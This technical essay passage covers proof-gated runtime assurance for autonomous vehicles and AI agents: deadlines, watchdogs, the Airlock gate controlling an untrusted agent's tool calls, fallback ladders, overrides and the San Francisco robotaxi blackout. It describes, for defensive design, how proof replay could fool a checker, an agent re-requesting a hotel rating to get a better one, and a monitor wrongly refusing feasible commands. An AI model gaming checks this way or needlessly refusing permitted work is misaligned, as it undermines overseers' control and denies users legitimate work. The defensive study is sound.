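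The interval differs in other situations. If the steering freezes straight ahead as the van enters a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the van is half a metre off course after 0.7 seconds. A reaction vessel that warms by 2 degrees a minute and can safely warm by another 20 degrees allows ten minutes, less the time the emergency cooling needs to take effect. The designer has to find the shortest interval for each phase of the task.

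Slowing down lengthens the interval. At 10 m/s the van stops in 8.3 metres, so with 50 metres free it could wait 4.2 seconds instead of 0.83.

A single fixed deadline, say 0.3 seconds, would be too long close to the lorry and needlessly short on an empty road. Stored plans avoid this problem because each contains its own deadline. A plan to cruise for three steps and then brake gives the next proof three steps to arrive, and the proof that came with the plan shows this wait is safe.

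### Timers, time stamps and old proofs

The component that detects a missed deadline must be separate from the one that may have failed, so engineers normally use a watchdog timer. The failures it can detect depend on what resets it. If the checker's operating system resets the timer ten times a second, the timer shows only that the operating system is running, and the checker may have been stuck on one proof for a minute. Storing a newly accepted plan should reset the timer instead, because the van depends on new plans being stored.

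A windowed watchdog also triggers when the signal comes too early, which catches a program stuck in a loop that only resets the timer. Either kind needs its own clock, because if it shares the checker's clock and that clock stops, the timer never runs out.

Detection can take longer than the timer's setting. If the timer runs for 0.3 seconds and the brake controller reads it every 0.1 seconds, almost 0.4 seconds can pass after the last signal before the van responds. The designer should use the longer figure for *D*.

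The device should measure a proof's age from when the sensors took their reading. If it starts the validity window on receipt, any delay in the prover or the network extends the window, without any proof covering the extra time.

Comparing time stamps from two computers introduces an error if their clocks disagree. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 50 parts per million, which is 0.18 seconds an hour. A device moving at 20 m/s travels 3.6 metres in 0.18 seconds. The device can avoid this error by numbering its sensor readings and requiring each proof to include the number of the reading it started from. It can then use its own clock alone to measure how old that reading is.

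Numbering the readings also prevents the reuse of old proofs. A proof that the van could safely cruise from reading 5,210 remains correct, so an attacker could record it and submit it again when the lorry is closer. A faulty network could also resubmit it by accident if it delivers a message twice. The checker therefore has to look up the reading, form the statement from it, refuse readings that are too old, and accept each proof only once.

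### Checking a proof while the van keeps moving

In Black-Box Simplex, as Mehmood and colleagues describe it, the decision module aborts a check that takes too long and uses the stored plan. Aborting wastes the work already done, even if the check needed only a few more milliseconds. The alternative is to prove from the start that the command will still be safe if it starts late.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the fullest recent treatment of this idea, in their October 2026 design for AI agents that use software tools. A gate called the Airlock stands between the untrusted agent and the tools. Under a contract, which states what must remain true, the Airlock repeats this cycle:

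1. It publishes a numbered view of the system, containing whatever the agent may see. Call the current number *k*.
2. It looks for a request, without waiting for one. A request names a tool and its input, the number *k*₀ of the view that the agent started from, and an allowance of *n* control steps. It also contains a proof.
3. A separate process starts checking the proof. If a newer request comes in, the Airlock cancels the old check.
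4. If the checker has accepted the proof and *k* is at most *k*₀ + *n*, the Airlock carries out the call. It then discards the acceptance, so the proof cannot authorise a second call.
5. The Airlock runs one step of a trusted control routine, adds one to *k*, and starts again.

The trusted control routine runs in every cycle, so it controls the system while the agent prepares its request and the checker evaluates it. The request becomes void after *n* steps, and the agent then has to start again from a newer view of the system.

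The proof has to establish what Ciliberto and colleagues call a delayed obligation:

for all states *s* and *s*′, if *s* fits view *k*₀ and satisfies the contract, and the control routine can lead from *s* to *s*′ in at most *n* steps, then the call is admissible at *s*′.

A call is admissible if the model allows at least one outcome and every state that may occur during the call satisfies the contract. Without the first condition, the gate would have to allow calls that the model doesn't cover. For example, if the van's model did not cover driving in reverse, "every outcome of reversing is safe" would be trivially true because the model would contain no such outcomes.

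Suppose finding and checking a proof for the van takes 420 milliseconds. With control steps of 0.1 seconds, the command can begin after the fifth step, so the proof has to cover those five steps, in which the van may travel 10 metres. If the command is to cruise for one more step, the original view must show 45.3 metres of free road, instead of the 35.3 needed without the delay.

The delay affects steering commands more. A proof for "pull out to pass the lorry" must cover every position the van might reach during those 10 metres. If the gap in the next lane is long enough only at the beginning, no valid proof exists for a five-step allowance, even though pulling out immediately would have been safe.

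Even five steps may be too few, because the Airlock picks up requests only between control steps. If the search takes 410 milliseconds and the check takes 10, the check can't begin until 500 milliseconds, and the command can't start until 600. If a designer divides 420 by 100 and rounds up, some proofs will expire just before the van can use them.

Running many provers in parallel does not avoid the delay, because the Airlock accepts a proof only if its view is newer than the last call. At 420 milliseconds per proof, the van could carry out a new command from its main controller about every 0.6 seconds at best. The trusted control routine would drive the rest of the time. The design therefore suits a van whose control routine can already keep to its lane and whose main controller makes occasional decisions, such as when to overtake, rather than a van steered ten times a second by a neural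 network.

### Idling, repairing or terminating

At each step, the control routine reads the state and chooses one of three actions. It idles if waiting one more period cannot break the contract. If waiting might break it and a correction is available, the routine makes the correction. Otherwise, it terminates the contract through an agreed procedure. The contract can be any precise statement, but the routine's tests must be simple enough for a program to decide immediately.

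Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a company that lets an agent run cloud computing jobs on a budget. The main condition is

*b* + *r* · *h* ≤ *B*

where *b* is the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, *h* the time reserved for shutting them down, and *B* the budget. The agent cannot spend the amount *r* · *h*, because the control routine needs it to stop the jobs. With invented figures, if the jobs cost up to €2 a minute and take up to five minutes to shut down, the reserve is €10. With a budget of €100 and a control step every minute, the routine can idle until the bill reaches €88. It then stops the jobs but leaves the contract open, so that the agent can propose something cheaper. If the contract's closing date is too near, it stops the jobs and closes the contract.

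For the van, the reserve is its stopping distance, and the contract is

*v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Idling means cruising in the lane. At 20 m/s the van can idle for one step if it has 35.3 metres free. With 35 metres free, it has to make a correction by braking for just over half a second, down to 16.7 m/s, and then has room to cruise for one more step. To terminate, it brakes to a standstill.

The contract must permit only states from which the van can still stop, because a rule against hitting anything would also allow states in which a crash is already unavoidable. The control routine can do the stopping, so each proof only has to show that the van will remain in a permitted state throughout the command. That makes the proofs shorter than those for stored plans. But engineers have to verify the control routine beforehand for every situation the contract permits, as they do for the backup controller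 in the Simplex architecture. This verification is practical for braking behind a stationary lorry but much harder for a crowded junction.

### The theorem and its four assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every instant from its start until it closes, including while a call is under way, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The result depends on four assumptions:

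- Sound checking: if the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
- Coverage: the models of the tools and the control routine include every state that the system can actually pass through, including changes that come from outside.
- Initialisation and control: the control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies it, and from any such state it passes only through others that do.
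- Execution: the Airlock runs the cycle as written. Operations follow one another without gaps, each ends with a fresh reading, and a call runs at most once, within its allowance and with an accepted proof.

The proof is an induction over the operations, much like the one for stored plans, with an extra step for the delay. Between the view and the call, the Airlock has run only control steps, at most *n* of them. By the coverage assumption, the model includes everything those steps can do, so the call begins in a state that the call's proof had to cover. Another call in between might have taken the system to a state outside that set, so the Airlock rejects proofs that start from a view older than the last call.

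Like the safety theorem for stored plans, this one does not guarantee that any request will succeed. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the results in Lean, a program for checking mathematics, but they leave measurements of how long proofs take and how many requests expire to later work. Their theorem therefore strongly supports the logic of delayed proofs, but it provides no evidence that a prover could produce proofs fast enough for a vehicle.

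The theorem also concerns the state as the tools report it. To conclude that the system is safe in the world, Ciliberto and colleagues also assume that the reported state is accurate and that satisfying the contract is enough to be safe. The first assumption may depend mainly on whether a hotel's confirmation is genuine if the system is a booking agent, and it depends partly on whether the cameras have seen the pedestrian if the system is a van.

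### What a physical device would add

Ciliberto and colleagues use only software tasks as worked examples, such as arranging a trip, paying bills and running computing jobs. They mention an autonomous car only to illustrate how hard it is to list every situation in which steering or braking could cause a crash. They expect requests to take seconds to prepare. A van that needs three seconds to prepare a request travels 60 metres in that time, so it would need 95.3 metres of free road to be allowed to cruise for one more step.

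For a vehicle, the most serious gap is that the allowance counts control steps, not time. If the computer stalls for a second between two steps, the van travels 20 metres while *k* stays the same. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest including pauses of up to some maximum length in the models. With pauses of up to 20 milliseconds, each step may cover 2.4 metres instead of 2, and five steps may cover 12.

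For longer pauses, they suggest protection such as a lease, a permission that expires unless the Airlock renews it. In the van, a brake controller with its own clock could hold the lease and start braking when it expires. A van needs both measures because the maximum pause is an assumption about a computer that may be failing.

The Airlock also waits for each call to finish before it runs the control routine again. This may do no harm when a payment hangs, but a steering command that never finishes would leave the van without control. The hardware therefore has to end every command after its 0.1 seconds.

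Termination also needs more care. When a contract closes, the cycle and the control routine both stop. A travel booking needs no attention after that, but a van on a hill may roll away. The van's termination procedure must therefore end by applying a parking brake that holds without power or further commands.

### How often late proofs would make the van brake

The van with stored plans needs 36,000 proofs an hour. If 1 proof in 1,000 is late, and the van's plan is to cruise for one step and then brake, it brakes at the first miss. It would therefore brake 36 times an hour, which is far too often.

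If the van stores three cruising steps before the braking begins, it needs 39.3 metres of free road instead of 35.3, but it brakes only when three proofs in a row are late. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is one in a billion at each step, so the van would brake for late proofs about once in 28,000 hours of driving, a millionth as often as before.

But missed deadlines are seldom independent. A junction full of cyclists is about as hard to reason about as it was a tenth of a second earlier. A prover that finishes one job late may start the next one late. A hot processor may slow down for minutes, and a radio outage delays every proof until the signal returns.

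If 1 proof in 1,000 is still late overall, but half of all late proofs are followed by another late one, the 36 misses an hour come in about 18 runs. A quarter of those runs last three steps or longer, so the van with three stored steps brakes between four and five times an hour.

| Cruising steps stored | Free road needed | Brakes per hour, independent misses | Brakes per hour, half of misses followed by another |
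|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 m | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 37.3 m | 0.036 | 9 |
| 3 | 39.3 m | 0.00004 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 43.3 m | Practically never | 1.1 |
| 15 | 63.3 m | Practically never | 0.001 |

The average miss rate is the same in both columns, so a designer cannot use it to decide how many steps to store. The designer needs to measure how long runs of late proofs last, preferably in the traffic where the van will work. But extra steps help only with short runs. To cruise through a ten-second outage, the van would need 233 metres of free road and a proof about what everyone else on that road might do in that time.

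### Trains whose permission can expire

Railways already use permissions that expire. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may move only within a movement authority, which permits it to run as far as a given point. On lines that use radio, a computer called a radio block centre sends these authorities, and the train's own computer brakes if the driver is about to overrun the end of one. Movement authorities raise the same timing problem as proofs, although the train relies on the centre that issues them instead of checking a mathematical proof. The system's specification, SUBSET-026, deals with this problem explicitly.

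The train's basic limit is the place where its current authority ends. If no new authority arrives, the train stops before that place, just as the van runs its stored plan. For instance, according to *Degraded situations (DEG)*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), a driver who gets no new authority after a fault in reading track transponders may not pass the end of the old one until the signaller allows it.

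Parts of an authority can also expire with time. ERA's *Section timer* describes a timer that can apply to one section of the route. When the timer reaches a value set by the trackside equipment, the train loses that section and its authority becomes shorter. This lets the signalling system reclaim track that a delayed train has not used. The system must not give the track to another train until the first train's timer has certainly run out, so it has to allow for any difference between the clocks.

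A separate timer covers lost radio contact. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the maximum time without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts. Another setting, M_NVCONTACT, determines whether the train makes an emergency stop, applies the ordinary service brake, or does not react. Each railway chooses its own values and transmits them to trains entering its network.

The German network operator's list, DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022), sets the limit at 40 seconds and specifies forced service braking as the reaction. The 40 seconds run from when the radio block centre created the last message the train received. If that message took 15 seconds to arrive, the train has 25 seconds left.

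At 300 km/h, a train covers 3.3 kilometres in the 40 seconds it can wait, while the van 50 metres from the lorry can wait only 0.68 seconds. The train can wait longer because the signalling system has reserved the track ahead of it, and the authority remains valid when the radio fails. But without the radio, the train cannot receive notice that the authority has been withdrawn, perhaps because of a landslide, so the timer limits how long it may keep running. A van cannot reserve the road, so a proof about other people's movements becomes less useful with every second, whether or not the radio works.

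Known gaps in radio coverage need not cause a stop. The track can signal a gap in advance, and the train then suspends the contact timer until it is past the gap. A van could do something similar before a tunnel if it first obtained a plan that covered the whole tunnel, but in traffic such a plan may not exist.

A change in who sends the messages can disrupt a timer, as can happen when a train passes from one radio block centre to the next. Swedish testers added a safety test for the contact timer at this handover in 2022, according to ERA's *Swedish Trackside Generic OBU Compatibility* (2023). The timer's settings are national values, which under ERA's *SUBSET-054* (2023) remain valid until the train receives new ones, often at a national border. A train that missed the update would therefore keep the previous country's deadline.

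Where a permission runs out also matters. *Comparison X2R5 ENG rules and HTD guideline* (ERTMS Users Group, 2023) says movement authorities should not end in places such as tunnels, level crossings and junctions. But the contact timer can run out anywhere. ETCS can transmit a list of areas where a train should not stop, but the ERTMS Users Group notes that this only informs the driver. A train that loses radio contact at the wrong moment could therefore brake to a stop in a tunnel.

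When a proof-gated van decides whether to accept a plan, its safety condition can rule out any plan whose braking would end on a railway crossing. Before reaching the crossing, the van would then need a plan that either stops short of it or continues to the far side, so a late proof could not leave it stopped on the rails.

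## Grading the response, allowing overrides and returning to service

A deadline determines when the van has to react to a missing proof, but not how strongly. Stopping in the road is an overreaction to one late proof, but it may be the best option left after a checker crash. The designer can therefore rank the responses from mild to drastic and state in advance what moves the device from each response to the next.

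### From a retry to cutting the power

For the van, the ladder might look like this:

| Rung | What happens | When the van moves down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | The controller submits the same command with a new proof | After one more failure |
| 2. More cautious command | The controller proposes something easier to prove, such as slowing gently | When this gets no proof either |
| 3. Stored plan | The van runs the rest of the plan that the checker last accepted | When failures keep recurring |
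| 4. Reduced mode | The van drives slowly and does not overtake | When proofs fail in this mode too, or the battery nears its reserve |
| 5. Safe place | The van drives to a lay-by or shoulder | When it cannot see or steer, or the way is blocked |
| 6. Stop | The van brakes to a standstill and holds | When the motors or brakes stop obeying |
| 7. Power off | Springs apply the brakes | There is no lower rung |

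The first three rungs overlap. The van starts on its stored plan at the first missed proof, and the controller retries while the van is still cruising on that plan. With three cruising steps stored, the controller has 0.3 seconds to retry before the brakes come on.

Rungs 4 and 5 also need permission. The van can use them only if the prover can still find proofs for slow driving or the stored plan already leads to the lay-by. Otherwise, the van drops from rung 3 to rung 6, so it is worth storing a plan that ends in a lay-by whenever the prover can find a proof for one.

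The starting rung depends on what went wrong:

| Failure | Starting rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command arrives without a proof | 2 | The prover probably ran out of time, and an easier statement may succeed |
| Nothing arrives | 3 | There may be no working controller to propose anything |
| Proof arrives late | 1, from a new sensor reading | Everything works, but the old reading is out of date |
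| Checker rejects the proof | 1, then 2 | Noise may explain one rejection but rarely two |
| Proof expires without renewal | 3, then 4 if renewals stay scarce | The stored plan still holds, but the supply of proofs is unreliable |
| Surroundings leave the range the proof assumed | 4 or lower | The stored plan may no longer be safe |
| Checker stops working | 3, to the end of the plan | Nothing can approve a new command |

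A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, however often the controller tries, but retries can still prevent checks from finishing. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, a new request cancels the check in progress, so if a check takes 150 milliseconds and the controller resubmits every 100 milliseconds, no check ever finishes.

Retrying also gives sensor errors more chances to affect the result. Suppose each camera frame has a 1% chance of missing a pedestrian, independently of the others. If the controller tries ten frames, the chance that at least one misses her is 9.6%, and that frame may yield an acceptable proof. Ciliberto and colleagues address a similar problem in their travel example, where an agent that requests a second hotel rating, hoping for a better one, gets the recorded rating back. The van's controller likewise needs to keep the pedestrian on record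 until several later frames show that she has gone.

### How drones move down the ladder

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, grades its responses to failures. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists them in order of severity: warn, hold position, return home, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. Termination switches off all the controllers and sets the outputs to fixed values, which can release a parachute. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* warns that there is no way to recover from termination.

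For most faults, the drone first holds its position for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice and intervene. Each later fallback needs less position information. If a drone flying by itself loses its position estimate, it tries to return home, which requires a global position. If it can't, it lands, which requires only a local position, or descends if it has no position estimate at all.

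When two faults call for different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. This is a sensible default for a drone, but the more severe action is not always the safer one. If one fault requires a train to stop and a fire alarm requires it to leave the tunnel, stopping is the more severe action and probably the worse one. The designer has to settle such conflicts separately for each phase of the task.

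A condition for moving down can also fail to trigger because data is missing. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. If PX4 has no estimate of the remaining flight time, this rule never triggers, and the operator gets no warning. The van should therefore treat a missing battery reading as a low one.

Larger uncrewed aircraft have a procedure for losing the radio link to their pilot. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe its stages:

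1. The link deteriorates. The aircraft waits for a set decision time before it declares the link lost.
2. It changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells air traffic control what has happened.
3. For a set period it generally continues on its current route, so that controllers can move other traffic out of the way.
4. It then follows a programmed route, which may lead to its destination, another airport or a holding pattern.
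5. If the link returns, the pilot and the controllers first agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its flight plan.

A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization set the decision time at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and at 240 seconds elsewhere. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in the shorter time and 24 kilometres in the longer. It can keep flying for that long because it already has a cleared route, as a train does when it has a movement authority.

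*5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, from the US rules for air traffic controllers, lists the minimum a lost-link procedure should contain: a route, points to circle, altitudes, communications, and places to end the flight if recovery is impossible. Controllers must have this information available. A van's stored plan is equally useful to the people nearby if they can tell what the van is about to do, which is a good reason to switch on the hazard lights at rung 3 rather than rung 6.

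Brief gaps do not need the full procedure. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a system that pairs a drone with a ground vehicle. When data about the carrier is lost briefly, the system uses a prediction instead. If the loss is prolonged, the system aborts the manoeuvre while the drone keeps flying stably.

### Refusing while good options remain

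A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still leave the device with no good way to finish its task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this in a driving simulator by injecting faults that made a car's planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. These faults don't necessarily cause a crash, and a Simplex monitor that watched only for unsafe driving detected none of them. With this monitor, the car completed its mission in about 44% of 108 runs, the same as with no monitor.

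Their own monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would break a driving limit or make the mission impossible, which raised the success rate to 73%. Predicting four steps ahead gave 72%, with about five fallbacks per run. Predicting only one step ahead gave 52%, with about 17 fallbacks, because by the time the monitor rejected a command, the car had few useful alternatives.

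Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 failed runs. The fallback had activated in all of them but was not enough, and 24 of the runs included a driving safety failure. The fallback cautiously kept to the lane and slowed down, but nobody had proved that this would work from the states in which it took over. A gate that stores a proven plan before each command is meant to prevent such failures.

The monitor also rejected some feasible commands. With no faults injected, the rate was 8% for a four-step look-ahead, 11% for six steps and 2% for eight. This erratic pattern is probably due to a small sample, since the success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth. But a rate of even roughly 8% would be alarming in a van that receives ten commands a second, because the monitor would wrongly refuse nearly one every second.

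### Acting without a proof

Sometimes every rung with a proof is bad. Suppose a robotaxi with passengers is in a tunnel when smoke blinds its cameras. No driving command has a proof, so the car stops, leaving them in the smoke. Driving on slowly along the tunnel wall might also be dangerous, but much less so. A gate that requires proof of absolute safety cannot compare the two risks.

An authorised override lets somebody make the device act without an accepted proof. It can be needed because no specification covers every emergency, and people may die while the device waits for a proof that doesn't exist. Similarly, on German lines with long tunnels, the driver can postpone a passenger's emergency brake until the train has left the tunnel.

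A magnetic lock on an escape route releases when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Nobody has to authorise this during the fire, because the designers decided beforehand that an unlocked door was less dangerous than a locked one. But anyone who can set off the alarm can open the door. Similarly, anyone who can trigger a device's override can bypass its proof gate, however good the proofs are.

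Overrides can also become routine. Suppose a van wrongly refuses a safe command once an hour and correctly refuses a dangerous one once in 1,000 hours. An operator who overrides every refusal is right 99.9% of the time and gets no sign of which refusal is correct.

### What happened when plants bypassed their interlocks

An interlock blocks an action, such as opening a valve, unless certain conditions hold. Accident investigations show several ways people end up bypassing interlocks.

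In April 2004, an operator at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, set out to drain a reactor he was cleaning. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that he had probably gone to the wrong reactor, which was full and under pressure. An interlock correctly kept its bottom valve shut, but the interlock must have looked broken to someone who believed the reactor was empty. He used an air hose provided for emergencies to open the valve anyway, and the escaping vinyl chloride exploded and killed five workers.

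In August 2008, operators at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, restarted a pesticide unit with interlocks bypassed. The interlocks were meant to keep a reactive chemical out of a vessel until the vessel held enough hot solvent. The reaction ran away and two workers died. According to the CSB, operators had got used to working around the temperature interlock because the vessel's heater was too weak to heat the solvent sufficiently.

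A second person's approval did not prevent an explosion at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, in August 2004. Technicians testing a steriliser wanted to skip the steps that wash out its explosive gas. Their supervisor also believed the chamber held no gas and let them use a password to skip those steps. The gas reached a burner and exploded, injuring four people.

People silence alarms for similar reasons. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, its chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically. He said the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night.

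These cases are good evidence of how overrides go wrong, but not of how often they do, because investigators examine accidents and nobody counts the times a bypass did no harm or saved a life. The cases do suggest that the most effective protection against routine overrides is to fix whatever causes the false refusals.

### Limiting an override

Two-person approval guards against a rash or malicious individual. To guard against a shared mistake as well, the second person needs an independent source of information, such as a different gauge or a look at the reactor itself.

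A temporary override can work like a lease that lapses after, say, 60 seconds, so that it doesn't become permanent. PX4's development version also limits overrides by location. It lets a designer set a second boundary inside a drone's outermost one. An operator can take over after the drone crosses the inner boundary, but crossing the outer one still triggers the more severe action. During the initial hold, moving the control sticks does not cancel the failsafe, so the operator has to change mode deliberately.

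A log makes misuse visible. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock keeps an append-only record of sensor readings and accepted requests, which both parties to a contract can read. A vehicle's log should also record overrides, and it should go to someone who can repair the specification, because ten overrides a day point to a problem with the gate.

The strongest restriction is to offer only actions that the designer has already shown to be harmless. The arm over the technician could have a button that raises it a few centimetres, away from the bench, to release a trapped hand. But whether an action is harmless depends on the circumstances. Creeping off a railway crossing at walking pace seems a reasonable option for the van, unless somebody is lying underneath it. That override should require a person beside the van to check underneath it and then turn a key, which also prevents remote attackers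 from using it.

A person can often help without bypassing the gate. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, either a computer model or a human reviewer, whose recorded verdict can serve as a premise in a proof. For example, a remote operator could confirm that a parked car is empty and locked. The prover would then not have to account for the car's door opening, but would still have to prove everything else. If the operator is wrong, the proof is worthless, but the damage is limited to what that one false premise permits.

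A ventilator needs no override in its gate if staff can disconnect it and ventilate the patient with a hand-squeezed bag. This is safer than a password override because nobody can disconnect the ventilator over the network.

### Handing over to a person

UN Regulation 157 gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the usual stopping manoeuvre begins. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who could take over at their own pace needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the van covers 520 metres in 26 seconds. Even with their hands back on the wheel, drivers in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

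The person also takes over in the situations the machine handles worst. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and its autopilot disconnected. The readings became valid again within about a minute, but by then the crew had put the aircraft into a stall they never recognised. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

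A device that hands over control for lack of a proof should tell the person whether the problem is the prover, the link, the checker or the road, and what it will do next and when. The failed step of a certificate is useless to a driver, who can quickly read a message such as "No proof for passing the cyclist, braking in 3 seconds". A remote operator also needs to know how old the video is.

The stored plan should keep running until the person has taken control, and silence should never count as approval. If nobody answers, the van continues down the ladder as if there were no operator. The uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can likewise fly its approach and land without hearing from anyone.

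When a person takes control, the designer has to decide whether the gate still applies. Keeping it active protects against a confused operator but may block the manoeuvre the operator took over to make. For a remote operator with a narrow view of the scene, an active gate seems the better default.

### Switching back without rapid alternation

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the main controller when the gate next accepts a plan. Mehmood and colleagues call this reverse switching. It can make a van alternate between braking and speeding up. Suppose the van is following a slower lorry and its main controller repeatedly plans to close the gap. The gate rejects a plan, and the van brakes for a tenth of a second. The gap widens, the next proof succeeds, the van speeds up, and the gate rejects a plan again.

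The usual cure is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a function *h* of the system's state that is positive while the backup controller can keep the system safe. They return control only if

*h* ≥ *m* · η · |*h*′|

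where *h*′ is the rate at which *h* is changing, η the length of a control step and *m* a number of steps greater than one. The system must also be far enough from its operating limits to stay within them for *m* steps. If *h* is the van's spare distance, changing at 2 metres per second, and *m* is 10, then the van needs at least 2 metres to spare.

This rule makes another switch within *m* steps unlikely but not impossible, since *h* may change faster once the main controller is back. Damare and colleagues considered a stricter version based on the fastest possible change in *h*, but it might leave the backup controller in charge for longer than necessary. They could accept a rule of thumb because safety depends only on the condition for taking control away from the main controller.

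*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a simpler form of hysteresis. The main controller regains control only when the system is well inside its safe region, by a chosen ratio. Another method is a dwell time, a minimum period before control can switch again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. A dwell time should delay only the return to the main controller, because delaying the switch to the fallback could cause a crash. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that designers may combine hysteresis with a dwell time.

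Some moves down the ladder should not reverse automatically. Once PX4 has sent a drone home because of its battery, it does not cancel the return if the battery estimate improves on the way. EU machinery law requires that resetting an emergency stop only permit a restart, not cause one. The Cruise car, by contrast, began to move again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, with a pedestrian underneath. For the van, automatic return to service makes sense after a few late proofs, but after a collision, an unexplained stop or a checker fault, a person should inspect the van before it moves.

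### Restarting the computer while the machine is running

If the computer has crashed, the quickest repair is often to restart it, and small embedded computers can restart very fast. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, use this to protect a machine whose controllers all share one processor:

1. In each control period, a verified safety controller runs first and puts its command in the actuator's buffer.
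2. The complex controller then proposes its own command, and a decision module replaces the safe command if the new one is safe.
3. Each safety task records its completion time in memory that survives a restart.
4. If a safety task has not finished by the time it normally would, a watchdog restarts the whole computer from a read-only copy of its software.
5. After the restart, the computer reruns the safety tasks that had not finished.

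The safety controller restarts along with everything else, so nothing computes commands during the restart. The machine stays safe only if the safety controller still meets its deadline. Suppose the van's brake controller has to produce a command every 100 milliseconds, needs 5 to calculate it, and normally finishes within 20. The watchdog reacts at 20 milliseconds and the calculation after the restart takes 5, so the restart can take at most 75.

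Other tasks tighten this limit. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, three tasks meet all their deadlines in normal operation, but one restart forces all three to run again, and the slowest misses its deadline even if the restart takes no time. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults make the safety software fall silent but never corrupt its output, that sensor readings stay correct, and that restarts do not follow one another too closely. A fault that recurs at every restart would violate the last assumption.

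A later paper, *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), relaxes some of the requirements and extends the approach to machines with nonlinear behaviour. Its controller keeps the machine safe as long as it updates the actuators at least once after every restart.

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) applies restarts to computers that an attacker may have taken over. After each restart, the computer stays off the network while it calculates how long the machine would remain safe under an attacker's full control. It then connects, and separate hardware forces the next restart before that time runs out. If the van is travelling at 10 metres per second with 50 metres free, and an attacker can accelerate it at 3 m/s², it can still stop if it regains control within 2.1 seconds. An attacker who can also steer leaves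 far less time, so the method suits a slowly heating tank better than a van in traffic.

A computer that runs a large prover may take a minute to restart, which is much too long for any of these schemes, but the small controller beside the brakes can run the stored plan in the meantime. The checker then has to resume while the van is moving or after it has stopped. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock does not take over a contract that is already running, because it cannot verify what happened before it started. A van with stored plans can be less strict, because its restarted checker needs only a proof that some plan is permanently safe from the van's present state.

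## Losing proofs through overload, outage and attack

A remote operator can help one van whose proofs have stopped arriving. If the same fault stops 800 vans, they all need that operator at once, and the fault may have cut the operator off too. Robotaxi companies have had such failures by accident, and an attacker could try to cause one.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the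 confirmations out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

A person's confirmation is only analogous to a proof, because the assistant looks at the scene and makes a judgement that no program can check. People therefore have to trust the assistant, whereas they need not trust a prover. But the car does not carry out the command without a confirmation, much as a proof-gated device does not act without a proof. The power cut is thus useful evidence about what happens when permissions run short, though not about how hard proofs are to find.

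In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that it detected the first dark signals around noon and that its cars had no notable problems with them for hours. At 3 pm it began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo attributed the delay to the number of requests, so it is unclear how much of it came from poor connections.

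Counts of the stalled cars differ. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that there were 1,593 stops. The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA probably counted each stop as a separate car, since 1,593 stops come to about two per car. Waymo also said some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the car, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals.

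At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo's representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even a few such instances can matter a good deal. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

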